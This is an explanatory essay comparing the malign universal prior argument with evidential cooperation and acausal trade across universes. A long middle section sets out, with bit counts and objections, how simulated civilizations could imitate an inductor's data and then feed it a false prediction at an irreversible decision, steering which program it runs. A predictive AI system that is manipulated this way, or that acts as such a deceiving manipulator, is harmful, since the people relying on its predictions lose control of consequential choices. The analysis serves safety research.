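# Influencing the universal prior compared with acausal trade and other strategies for affecting other universes

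## The universal prior and the ways a civilization could affect other universes

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It gives every computer program a weight that shrinks as the program gets longer, and it bases each prediction on the combined weight of the programs that reproduce the data so far. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as a formal answer to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. No computer can apply the rule exactly, so theorists treat it as an ideal of learning from data.

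Some of the programs in the universal prior simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent life. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents an argument, which he credits to the computer scientist Paul Christiano, that the inhabitants could work out that their own behaviour contributes to the prior and use this to influence people in other universes who rely on it. A civilization that cares about places it can never visit might instead help distant strangers because it expects similar strangers to do the same, make bargains through prediction alone, or leave other universes alone. Which of these it would prefer depends partly on how the prior works and partly on what counts as a good reason for acting.

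### The rule and its formula

Solomonoff's rule starts from a universal computer, one that can run any program whatever if someone feeds it the right input. The computer reads its program from a tape one bit at a time and prints bits that it can never take back. Suppose that a fair coin decides every bit on the tape. The universal prior of a string *x* is then the probability that the printed output starts with *x*. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and so Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the rule as a sum:

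$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the computer and ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. The sum runs over every program that makes *U* print something starting with *x* but would no longer do so if any bits were removed from its end. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $\lambda_U(x1)/\lambda_U(x)$, the share of these programs' total weight that belongs to those that print a 1 next. The shares for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print *x* and then nothing more; rescaling the shares corrects this. An inductor is anyone or anything that predicts in this way, exactly or approximately.

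A simplified example uses only two programs, with invented lengths. Program A is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever. Program B is 13 bits long and prints ten zeros, then ones forever. A starts with weight 1/1,024 and B with 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. Both programs print ten zeros first, so seeing those zeros doesn't change the ratio. The inductor therefore expects the eleventh bit to be 0 with probability 8/9, about 89%. A 1 would eliminate A and leave B with all the weight.

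Data can also shift the weight gradually. Suppose program C is a 4-bit instruction to copy whatever comes next on the tape to the output. Each zero C has to match requires one more lucky coin toss, which halves its weight. Before any data arrive, C outweighs A by 64 to 1. After six zeros their weights are equal, and after ten, A outweighs C by 16 to 1.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the universal prior, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. Eight 13-bit programs that make the same predictions have the same combined weight as a single 10-bit program. Running time doesn't affect weight, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it needs a trillion years to print its first bit.

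The case for the rule rests largely on a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it, if a computable process governs the data, the inductor's probabilities converge on the true ones, and its total error over infinitely many predictions is finite. The theorem does not determine when the errors occur, so one could come when a prediction matters a great deal. The intended model is the program that predicts the data by describing their real source, with nobody interfering. Rival programs that have matched it on every bit so far keep their weight, even if their later output differs, just as B kept its weight next to A.

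### Which computer, and why nobody can finish the sum

The lengths in the formula depend on the choice of *U*. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how large the effect can be, using a string of a million random coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no short program for that string, and gives it a probability of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Müller then defines a second computer that prints the string when its input is 0. When the input starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This second computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above one half.

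Any universal computer can imitate any other once it has read a fixed translation program, so versions of the prior based on different computers differ by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be astronomically large. Müller argues that no method could remove this dependence on the choice of computer, since relabelling the strings always yields another candidate with an equal claim. Defenders of the rule reply that the different versions reach the same predictions after enough data. This is true of the ideal rule, but Neth points out that in the short run the versions can disagree about almost anything. For example, on a suitably odd computer, "ten zeros, then ones" is a simpler pattern than "zeros for ever". Likewise, the program that simulates a civilization may be short on one computer and very long on another.

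The universal prior cannot be computed exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever print something. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) traces the difficulty to the length of the shortest program for a string, which no algorithm can compute for every string. One can still approximate the prior from below. The method in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* is to run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to the total as soon as it produces the right output. The total approaches the true value, but nobody can tell at a given stage how much is missing.

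Neth's dilemma combines the two difficulties. Anyone who actually makes predictions has to approximate, and different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so the appeal to "enough data" fails for any inductor that could exist. The skeptical post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* applies uncomputability to the simulated civilizations as well. They are computations, so strictly speaking they can neither use the universal prior nor simulate anyone who does. Any argument about influencing the prior must therefore concern inductors that use an approximation, and must assume that the approximation still gives weight to programs that contain civilizations.

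### Universes inside short programs

A program can describe a universe with only a starting state and a law that turns each state into the next. Both can be short even if the resulting history is long and intricate. A description of a whole universe can therefore be shorter than a description of part of it. A program that starts from the Earth needs a complicated starting state, while the universe may have begun in a simple one.

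Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, describes a very short program that runs every computable universe. It goes through a list of all possible programs, giving every second step to the first program, every second remaining step to the next, and so on, so every moment of every universe is eventually computed. Running all the universes takes less information than running a single chosen universe with a particular pattern of random noise, because the program for that universe would have to include the noise bit by bit.

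Xu estimates the weight that the universal prior gives to a program simulating an inhabited universe. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output channel, the part of the simulated universe that the program reads as its output (for instance, one cell sampled at regular intervals). With 6 bytes for the rules, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which gives a weight of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁹. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The weight matters only in comparison with those of other programs that fit the same data, and Xu estimates that it takes at least a megabyte to single out an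 important decision that someone makes with the prior.

The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the least certain part of the estimate. Xu, who says he is no expert, points to a ten-cell pattern that grows without end and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. Growth and copying fall well short of evolution, let alone intelligence. He has a better, more general argument that natural selection is a simple regularity and is likely to appear in many universes with enough room and time.

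### Caring about places out of reach

No signal or vehicle passes between the universes in question, but their inhabitants may still care about what happens in one another's universes. Someone who thinks that suffering is bad does not usually mean only suffering within a certain distance. A civilization whose values are not tied to a place has as much reason to prevent misery in another universe as in its own, provided that the other universe exists and that something the civilization does makes a difference there. It may even have more to gain there, since *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that efforts towards a goal in one universe may bring diminishing returns.

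Many values give a civilization no reason to influence other universes. A ruler who wants only a long life and a large palace, for example, does not care what happens in them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) therefore makes concern for distant civilizations a condition of its proposal for cooperating with them.

Concern for other universes requires that they exist. Infinite space would be enough for some purposes, since it would contain regions that never exchange a signal, and Oesterheld counts an infinite space with many inhabitants as a multiverse. A bolder belief is that all computable universes exist. The usual starting point is Schmidhuber's short program that computes all of them. If simpler explanations deserve more credence, then the collection of all universes explains what we see better than one noisy universe does. One can dispute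 whether the program's shortness implies that something runs it, and Schmidhuber describes the view's attraction as partly aesthetic. But a civilization that accepts the view would believe that every inductor a program could describe exists and makes real decisions.

### Choosing when nothing passes between the parties

Whether a civilization should act on its concern depends on its theory of rational choice. Suppose Alice and a near copy of her face a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each can press a button that gives the other $3 or a button that gives herself $1. Neither can see what the other does, and each cares only about her own money. If both give, each gets $3, and if both keep, each gets $1. If only one gives, she gets nothing and the other gets $4.

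Under causal decision theory, Alice chooses by what her act causes. Her choice has no effect on the copy's, and she is a dollar richer if she keeps, whatever the copy does, so she keeps. Under evidential decision theory, she chooses by what her act is evidence for. Suppose the copy makes the same choice as Alice 90% of the time. Her expected payoff is 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 if she gives and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $4 = $1.30 if she keeps, so she gives. She would give at any rate of agreement above two-thirds.

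Causal theorists object that Alice's choice is only evidence of whether the copy sends her money and does not affect it. Evidential theorists answer that near copies who follow the causal theorists' advice reliably get $1 each, while those who ignore it get $3. Oesterheld adapts an example from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty participants can each give $2 to everyone else or take $5. Each gets $38 if everyone gives but only $5 if everyone takes. Alice does not need to check what the copy did. According to *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, it is enough to know beforehand that the copy reasons in a similar way. The two schools overlap somewhat, since *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists some variants of causal decision theory among the views that take such evidence into account.

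The third theory, updateless decision theory, differs from evidential decision theory when a coin decides who goes first and the second player sees the first one's choice. Suppose Alice goes second and finds that the copy has given her $3. Her choice can't be evidence about something she already knows, so even evidential decision theory now advises her to keep the extra dollar. The copy would do the same in her place, and a copy that foresees this has no reason to give when she goes first, so both end up with $1. Updateless decision theory tells Alice to follow the policy she would have chosen before the coin toss. If both players adopt the policy "give if first, and give in return if second", each earns $3, so an updateless Alice gives, even though she would now get more by keeping. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a related route to cooperation for agents who can bind themselves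 in advance, and adds that a common ancestor of two such agents would want both of them to do it.

Civilizations in separate universes are in a similar position to Alice and her copy, except that they may want very different things. They have four strategies. Prior manipulation means acting in one universe so that programs containing that universe make predictions that steer an inductor in another. The civilization that attempts this is the manipulator, and the civilization whose decisions depend on the predictions is its target. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of distant agents because one's own choice to do so is evidence that similar agents make the same choice. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does in return. In simulation-based acausal trade, one party simulates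 the other and rewards or punishes the simulated copies so that the original takes the offer into account. Non-interference is a policy of not manipulating or coercing other civilizations, in the expectation that they will hold back too.

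## How a civilization would influence an inductor's predictions

A program that simulates a civilization may print bits that depend on what the civilization does. If the program has matched all the inductor's data so far, its next bit counts towards the prediction. In 2016, Christiano described how a civilization could exploit this. In 2021, he retold the argument as a story about a very old civilization, in reply to the researcher Michael Cohen, who doubted that the plan could work.

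### The plan

In Christiano's story, a civilization studies physics for a very long time and finds that its laws are extremely simple in one model of computation. His example is a Turing machine (an idealized computer that follows a fixed table of instructions) with only 22 states. The civilization has also simulated huge numbers of other civilizations, and it knows that perhaps one in a million of them defines the universal prior with something like Turing machines. A prior defined that way gives high weight to programs containing the civilization's universe. The civilization can't tell whether anybody is running such a program, but it may think the possibility is worth a small investment.

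The civilization then looks for output channels that it can control. Most are useless because they start carrying bits long before anyone evolves. Others start very late, or only after something that never happens naturally, such as a particle collision of unprecedented energy. The civilization can stage the collision and control what follows. It could also arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or build a quadrillion cameras that all record the same thing. An inhabitant of the Game of Life might take over the region around the cells that were alive at the beginning, a region that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests would be simpler to specify than others. The civilization can use many channels at once.

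The civilization next chooses its targets. It simulates universes it cares about, finds the inductors whose predictions guide important decisions, and records the data each has received. It favours decisions it would most like to change, and inductors whose version of the prior gives the civilization's universe a short description. If it cannot run enough simulations, it has to work out the likely targets by theory, which Christiano imagines as a scientific project lasting billions of years.

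The civilization now writes a target's data into a channel. The output has to match everything the target has seen, since one wrong bit eliminates the program. Different targets have different data, so the civilization picks among them at random, choosing the more valuable ones more often. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that it picks data *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the probability that some rival method of prediction gives to the same data. Then, whatever the rival,

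$$\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{m(x)} \ge 0$$

No rival can have a better logarithmic score when averaged over the targets in these proportions, and this score determines how weight shifts in the prior. Christiano concludes that the manipulators' share of the weight tends to grow as targets collect more data. This result is an average across targets, and the manipulators may rarely pick a particular target.

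The manipulators predict accurately only to gain influence over the inductor, and they make a false prediction when a decision matters enough. For example, a target might use its inductor to decide what program to write and run next. Xu points out that manipulators could steer the target towards a program that serves their values, or even one that recreates them in the target's universe. The inductor will stop relying on the program that made the false prediction once real data contradict it, so the manipulators save the false prediction for a decision that the target cannot reverse.

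Collecting more data first gives the target little protection, because the manipulators can wait, and Christiano expects waiting to hurt them less than collecting the extra data hurts the target. An inductor that guides only small, recoverable decisions is safer, because each harmful prediction uses up some of the manipulators' weight, which limits the total damage they can do.

Deceiving the target does not make the manipulators' program longer, so honest programs gain no advantage in simplicity by not deceiving. In the example of the two programs that print ten zeros, the one that then switched to ones was three bits longer because it needed an instruction to switch. The manipulators' program needs no such instruction, because the people in the universe it simulates decide for their own reasons to deceive the target.

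### Counting the bits

The advantage of the manipulators depends on how long their program is compared with the intended model. If the lengths are ℓ<sub>M</sub> and ℓ<sub>I</sub> bits, and both programs have matched the data so far, then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the manipulators' program}}{\text{weight of the intended model}} = 2^{\,\ell_I-\ell_M}$$

A lead of 10 bits, for example, means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

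The intended model has to describe the target's universe and a rule for reading the target's sensor. To reproduce what a camera records, for example, a program must locate the camera, follow it through space and decode the way it stores images, and whoever built the camera had no reason to make this easy. For illustration, Christiano supposes that the rule takes 1,000 bits, while a rule that reads the highest-energy events in a universe takes 600. The manipulators can choose the shorter rule, but they must also pick a target at random, and picking one of 2<sup>k</sup> equally likely targets uses *k* bits of the program's input.

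The anthropic update reduces the number of bits this takes. Manipulators don't care about inductors whose version of the prior gives the manipulators' universe negligible weight. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which saves another 10.

The chance that a civilization never attempts the plan reduces these savings. Christiano allows for a civilization that randomizes and makes the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which subtracts 7 bits. The table combines these figures with two invented ones, 200 bits for each universe and 400 bits for picking one target out of all inductors. With the 400-bit figure, the two programs are equally long before the last three adjustments.

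| Item | Intended model | Manipulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 200 | 200 |
| Rule for reading the output | 1,000 | 600 |
| Picking the target from all inductors | 0 | 400 |
| Ignoring inductors with an unfavourable version of the prior | 0 | −20 to −30 |
| Ignoring unimportant decisions | 0 | −10 |
| Attempting the plan with probability 1% | 0 | +7 |
| Total in bits | 1,200 | 1,167 to 1,177 |

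The manipulators have an advantage of 23 to 33 bits, so the odds against the intended model are between 8 million to 1 and 9 billion to 1, and the inductor would expect whatever the manipulators wrote. The result is very sensitive to the invented figures. If picking a target took 440 bits instead of 400, the odds would favour the intended model by between 128 and 131,000 to 1. Christiano thinks picking a target would really take few bits, because the number depends only on how many predictions the manipulators want to influence. With a quadrillion equally valuable predictions, it would be about 50 bits.

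The 7 bits for a half-hearted attempt seem wasteful, and Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the benefit along with the resources spent. Someone who buys a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1% spends only a dollar on average, but will probably not get the shoes. Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. If the manipulators outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the prediction. If they halve their probability of acting, the odds fall to 500 to 1 and they still have 99.8%. Even at a tenth of the original odds, they would have 99%. This reply depends on the intended model being their only serious rival. Other manipulators competing for the same target would change the calculation.

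A target can try to remove part of the anthropic update. Xu suggests that it could choose its version of the prior at random, for instance by making the choice depend on precise historical details. Manipulators would then have to simulate that history accurately to know whether the target's version favoured them. If they couldn't, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits, and their lead in the example above would shrink to 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1. The defence fails against a civilization with enough computing power to reproduce the history.

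### Whether the inhabitants can find their output channel

Cohen's main objection is that a simulated civilization cannot learn how the program simulating it produces output from its universe. He considers a Turing machine that simulates the universe in working memory on some tapes and writes its output on another. The output never affects the working memory, so the inhabitants cannot run an experiment to find out what the machine has written.

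The inhabitants cannot deduce the output rule either. In Cohen's example, a machine with 10 states has 80 situations in which it might write something, and in each it can write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>38</sup>, possible output rules, all equally likely even to someone who knows every law of the simulated universe. For each rule that prints a 1 when a certain event happens, another equally simple rule prints a 0. The inhabitants also have no reason to think that the machine is more likely to read from an obvious place, such as a giant beacon.

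Christiano answered that the same ignorance affects the intended model. None of those 10<sup>38</sup> simple rules reads the recording of a particular camera. A machine that does so needs many extra states, so the inhabitants should compare longer rules. They need only find some that are simpler than the rule for the camera and that they can control. Every program containing their universe contributes to the prior in proportion to its own weight, so they do not have to guess which rule is correct.

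The symmetry between 0 and 1 also reduces the manipulators' weight in the prior by only one bit. Suppose a target has seen 0100 and the manipulators want it to expect a 1 next. They send 01001, using light of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints 10110, which doesn't match the target's data, so it has no effect on the prediction. The programs that decode the signal as intended do match, and they all predict a 1.

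This reply seems right about the symmetry. Cohen later accepted that if inhabitants write a certain 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe, the output is slightly more likely to contain it. He still thought the effect was too small and imprecise to be of much use. Whether he is right depends on how the lengths of the rules compare, and he proposed a rival model that threatens the manipulators more than the intended model does.

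The manipulators' rival is a program that makes the anthropic update directly. It searches simulated universes for inductors facing important decisions and prints their data, without leaving the choice to any civilization. It gets the same savings as the manipulators but involves no one with a motive to deceive. Cohen estimated that it needs 30 bits beyond what the two approaches share. For the manipulators he allowed 18 bits for a civilization to emerge, 18 for the output not to have begun by then, 40 for the civilization to guess the channel correctly, 15 for it to decide to imitate the targets' data and 5 for it to decide to deceive them. That totals 96 bits, which would favor the direct program by 66 bits, or odds of about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 1.

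He attached wide ranges to these figures, including 18 to 150 bits for guessing the channel. The last two items together imply that only about one civilization in a million attempts the plan, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Christiano also objected that if the honest program may search many universes for important decisions, the manipulators' program may search many universes for a conspicuous signal of the sort a civilization would build on purpose. He thought the signal would very likely be easier to specify. Cohen agreed that such a search would save the manipulators many bits, and guessed that the two searches would differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Even that gap means odds of between 256 and 33,000 to 1, and nobody knows the programs' lengths well enough to say which one the odds favour.

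In the same exchange, Cohen supposed that a civilization that believed it was being simulated for its predictions would fear being switched off after a false one, and would therefore change nothing. Christiano considered this a mistake, because the civilization exists in infinitely many programs and ending one would not end the civilization.

### Whether a computable civilization can predict its targets

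The plan also requires manipulators to find out what inductors in other universes are doing. Because the universal prior is uncomputable, manipulators can simulate only inductors that use a computable substitute for it. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that there may be no substitute that manipulators can both understand and influence.

One difficulty is that the manipulators' simulation of the target may run too slowly to show them what to output. Suppose the target's inductor runs many programs, including the one that contains the manipulators. Their universe then contains a simulation of the target's universe, which contains a slower simulation of their own. Each level must also compute galaxies irrelevant to the plan, so the inner copy falls further behind. By the time the simulated inductor reads a bit from the copy, the corresponding event is in the manipulators' distant past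 and they can no longer change it. They would have to forecast what the target will need to see, perhaps over an extremely long period.

A practical inductor also has limited time, so its designers would probably favour fast programs over slow ones, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does. A program that spends billions of simulated years waiting for a civilization to evolve would receive little weight, however short it was. Manipulators can influence the exact prior, but they cannot predict its users, and the users they can predict rely on fast approximations that they cannot influence.

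Critics of this objection replied that prediction rarely requires a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which arguments will impress it and exploit the other nine's weaknesses without simulating the government. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead and then assumes random play can still choose good moves, even though its opponent is also trying to predict it. But nostalgebraist doubted that the errors would stay small. If each simulated inductor is a rougher approximation than the one outside it, the errors may accumulate from level to level, and nobody has shown that the series converges.

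The manipulators can do better if the target has an oracle, a device that returns exact probabilities from the universal prior. No program can imitate the device, but a program can simulate everything up to its first use. The manipulators then know what data the target will feed in, and they write those data followed by a false continuation. After that, they can guess the oracle's answers, which takes one bit for each bit of output. The intended model cannot compute the answers either and needs the same number of bits, so the manipulators are at no disadvantage.

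The argument is therefore strongest for an ideal inductor consulted on an early and important question, and much weaker for inductors that run on ordinary computers. Xu notes that a universe with very fast civilizations might still have influence under a speed prior, but a time limit may exclude simulated universes altogether.

### Simulations of the target

Cole Wyeth, who has written several defences of ideal induction, had rejected the argument for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior gives a high probability to living in a simulation whose owners interfere, then an inductor is right to expect interference, and nobody has tricked it. He partly gave up this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025).

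Wyeth changed his mind because the prior takes no account of where an inductor is. People know that anything that makes predictions about a universe is part of that universe. Solomonoff's rule doesn't assume this, so it treats data from a robot's sensors as no more natural than data from the inside of a star. The intended model therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from an intelligent being on a certain planet. Manipulators imitate only decision-makers, so most of this information adds nothing to the length of their program. Wyeth thinks the outcome depends on whether the description of the manipulators' laws of physics is longer than a pointer to the target. He isn't sure which is longer, but finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

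Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, had described a version in which the target's universe and the manipulators' universe have the same laws but different starting conditions. The manipulators colonize their universe and build a trillion replicas of the target's world, each with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. A program that reproduces the target's data from the original world needs the laws, the original starting conditions and a pointer to the target's planet. A program that uses a replica needs the same laws, the other starting conditions and a pointer to the replica. Dai considers the two programs about equally long, because the replicas and machines arise from the laws and need no separate description. The trillion replica programs would then together outweigh the original by a trillion to 1, or about 40 bits. If only one civilization in a thousand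 builds replicas, the advantage falls to about 30 bits.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that adding replicas does not lengthen the pointers. Singling out one of a trillion similar things takes 40 bits, so if the pointers must grow by that much, the gain disappears. In the discussion below his post, Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. More replicas can still help if they occupy a larger share of the places from which a simple rule might read. That share must then be compared with the share that the real target occupies in its own universe, so the number of replicas alone does not settle the question.

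A target that passes through many easily described moments without interference should also come to doubt that it is in a replica. Wyeth points out that a complete description of a replica has to say when the interference happens. Fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so easily described moments become rarer as history goes on. Dai had partly anticipated this argument, noting that manipulators can keep up the number of replicas by shutting one down after interfering and starting again from an undisturbed copy. Wyeth accepts that the target may learn only slowly, and that fear of interference could affect its decisions for many years.

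The manipulators still have to meet several conditions. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life that is not written into its program, and provide a great deal of computing power. Life probably has to evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a late moment may be long. (Xu replies that a patient civilization can wait for a late moment whose number is round and so takes few bits to write down.) The target's universe must be computable, and the target must be able to reason about the manipulators well enough for their plans to affect its predictions. The manipulators must also care a great deal about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical error, and they may have to coordinate with rivals. He concludes that the universal prior probably cannot be manipulated in practice.

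### What the manipulators need and what they pay

An inductor targeted by prior manipulation gets nothing in return and need not consent or know that the manipulators exist. It does have to compute, or correctly estimate, what a simulated civilization would do, because the manipulators' choices affect it only through that calculation. Christiano's main doubt about the plan is that an inductor may have too little time to reason about distant civilizations. Its predictions then wouldn't respond to their plans, and they would have no reason to try to influence it.

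The manipulators choose the channels, write the data and continue for as long as they think it worthwhile, but they receive no signal from the target's universe, so they never learn whether they have succeeded. If their theory of how inductors define the prior is wrong, they could waste the entire effort without finding out.

The civilization does most of the work before it sends the first bit. It has to understand its own physics completely and study other civilizations in enough detail to predict their data. Xu treats the amount of work as relatively fixed, so a civilization can spread it over many target universes, although it would rise sharply if the targets' decisions depended on fine historical detail. In Christiano's scenario, the civilization does the equivalent of a billion billion years of research, which he describes as a tiny fraction of its resources.

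Writing the output takes few resources by comparison. Many of the channels in Christiano's story require control of only a few places, and the rest of the civilization can carry on as before. Adding targets mainly uses up weight in the prior rather than energy. Each time the manipulators double the number of equally valuable targets, each target takes another bit to specify, which halves the odds in the manipulators' favour.

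## Cooperation through correlated decisions

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a civilization serves distant agents' values within its own universe and takes its choice as evidence that similar agents do the same. Unlike prior manipulation, ECL has no target and doesn't involve deceiving anyone or altering their beliefs. It also doesn't involve simulating a particular partner. In both ECL and prior manipulation, the civilization never finds out whether its plan worked.

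Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. "Superrationality" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperating because others who reason the same way will reach the same conclusion. Few people work on the idea. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists papers from 2017 to 2025, but ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

The plan is worthwhile only if civilizations can help one another with little sacrifice. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a civilization wants only to reduce suffering and has already removed nearly all of it. More work on suffering would add 1 unit of value by its own standards. The same effort could create a happy society with art and science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Another civilization cares only about art and has made nearly everything interesting it can think of, but its universe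 is full of misery that it could easily relieve. Both do better if each works on what the other wants. Civilizations can also help by not doing something, such as attempting manipulation.

### A shared project

Suppose two civilizations in separate universes have different values, and each must choose between a selfish project and a shared one. The selfish project adds 10 to the choosing civilization's values, while the shared project adds 7 to the values of both. If both choose the shared project, each ends up with 14, and if both are selfish, each gets 10. But whatever the other does, a civilization gets 3 more by being selfish.

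Let $p_C$ be the probability that the other chooses the shared project given that the first one does, and $p_D$ the probability that it does so given that the first one is selfish. An evidential reasoner expects $7+7p_C$ from the shared project and $10+7p_D$ from the selfish one. It therefore cooperates if

$$p_C-p_D>\tfrac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

If the two civilizations make the same choice 80% of the time, one civilization's decision to cooperate raises the probability that the other does by 0.6, and cooperation has the higher expected value, 12.6 against 11.4. The threshold for this rise is the loss from helping divided by the benefit to the other civilization, which matches Oesterheld's formula for two agents who can each give the other a reward or keep a smaller one. At 80% agreement, the reward given must be at least five-thirds of the reward given up.

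Civilizations that evolved separately are unlikely to be similar enough to pass the 3/7 test. Suppose instead that N other civilizations face the same choice, and that each shared project adds 7 to the values of every one of them. Cooperation now pays if

$$N(p_C-p_D)>\tfrac{3}{7}$$

With 1,000 others, a 0.05 percentage point rise in each one's probability of cooperating is enough. Oesterheld imagines that 99.99% of agents in the multiverse do not correlate with us at all. If a billion others do, and our cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. He says this is not a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge prize, because a large number of extra cooperators is very likely as long as the agents decide mostly independently of one another.

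A larger world helps in this way only if each project benefits many parties. If a shared project helped its builder and one stranger chosen at random, each of the N others would have a 1 in N chance of choosing any given civilization. The N's would cancel and the threshold would return to 3/7. Projects can benefit many parties if many civilizations have the same values. But then some of the others will probably share the first civilization's values, and that civilization loses something when they cooperate.

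To include them, divide the civilizations into two groups with different values. A selfish project adds 10 to the values of the builder's group, and a shared project adds 7 to the values of each group. Suppose *M* others belong to the first civilization's group and *N* belong to the other. Let $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_o$ be the amounts by which its cooperation raises the probability of cooperation in its own group and in the other group. Each additional cooperator in its own group costs its values 3, so it should cooperate if

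$$7N\Delta_o>3(1+M\Delta_s)$$

With a million civilizations in each group, let $\Delta_o$ be 0.0001 and $\Delta_s$ be 0.0002. The left side is then 700 and the right side is 603, so cooperation is worthwhile. If $\Delta_s$ is 0.0003, the right side becomes 903 and cooperation is not worthwhile. So in a very large world, the ratio between the two kinds of correlation matters more than how weak they are. Oesterheld expects agents with very different values to reason about such choices in similar ways, since a theory of rational choice covers how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. But if agents with the same values reason much more alike than agents with different values do, the case for cooperation can fail however large the world is.

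### Whom to help

A civilization can receive help from civilizations other than the ones it helps. In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, each person on a long list can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody knows their own position. Anyone who gives has reason to think that the person before them, who reasons the same way, also gives, so giving is worth about $5 and keeping is worth $2.

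The scheme breaks down if people know their positions. The first person has nobody before them, so they keep the $2. The second can work this out and also keeps it, and so on down the list. Updateless agents would still give, since giving is the better policy for someone who might be anywhere on the list. A powerful civilization that meets a weak one is like someone who knows they are near the top of the list. It has reason to be kind because it may be weak compared with other civilizations, and it hopes they will reason as it does.

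Oesterheld uses this to explain why inhabitants of complicated universes should help those of simple ones. People in a universe like the Game of Life may see no need for other universes to explain their own, because its laws are simple. People in a complicated universe have more reason to believe in the whole collection of universes, which may have a shorter description than their universe alone. The first group may therefore cooperate only with others in its own universe, while the second can help the first without getting help from it in return. This is also a problem for prior manipulation, because the civilizations with the shortest programs have the most influence over the prior but may have the least reason to believe that there is anyone in other universes to influence.

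A cooperator can safely exclude agents who never treat correlated decisions as a reason to cooperate. *Anthropic decision theory* explains that anyone who cooperated with a causal decision theorist would get nothing back. Oesterheld warns against stricter exclusions, because an agent that looks for excuses to exclude others has evidence that others are doing the same to it. Convincingly pretending to help may be rewarded in ordinary cooperation, but here nobody observes the pretence, and an agent that pretends should expect similar agents to pretend too.

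### Compromise values

A cooperating civilization has to decide how much to care about each set of values. The usual answer is to maximize a weighted sum of everyone's values, called the compromise values. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi supports this. It assumes that each party and the compromise have consistent preferences over gambles. If the compromise ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every party does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' values.

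All the parties should use the same weights for each other's values. Suppose civilization A gives its own values twice the weight of B's, and B does the reverse. A will pass up a chance to give B 1.5 units by giving up 1 unit itself, and B will pass up the same chance to help A. If both had accepted, each would be better off by 0.5 units. Once they have settled on common weights, a civilization may spend most of its resources on strangers' values if it can serve those most efficiently.

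Choosing the weights is difficult because multiplying every number in someone's values by 100 changes none of their own choices but would let them dominate the sum. One remedy is to rescale all values so that each party's best possible outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would spend half her resources on his wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to agree. He therefore wants weights that give every party the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

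The weights also depend on when the parties choose them. In another of his examples, a distant machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cake, and two people will each control half of its output. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other the reverse. Each can send themselves one portion or send the other 1.2 portions. If they agree in advance to send everything to whoever prefers the flavour made, that person gets 2.2 portions. A portion of the favourite flavour counts as 2 and a portion of the other as 1, so if both flavours are equally likely, each expects 2.2 from the agreement and 1.5 from keeping their own portions. Once they learn that the cake is vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to break the agreement. Updateless agents keep to it, so they can make bargains that would otherwise fail once the parties learned more.

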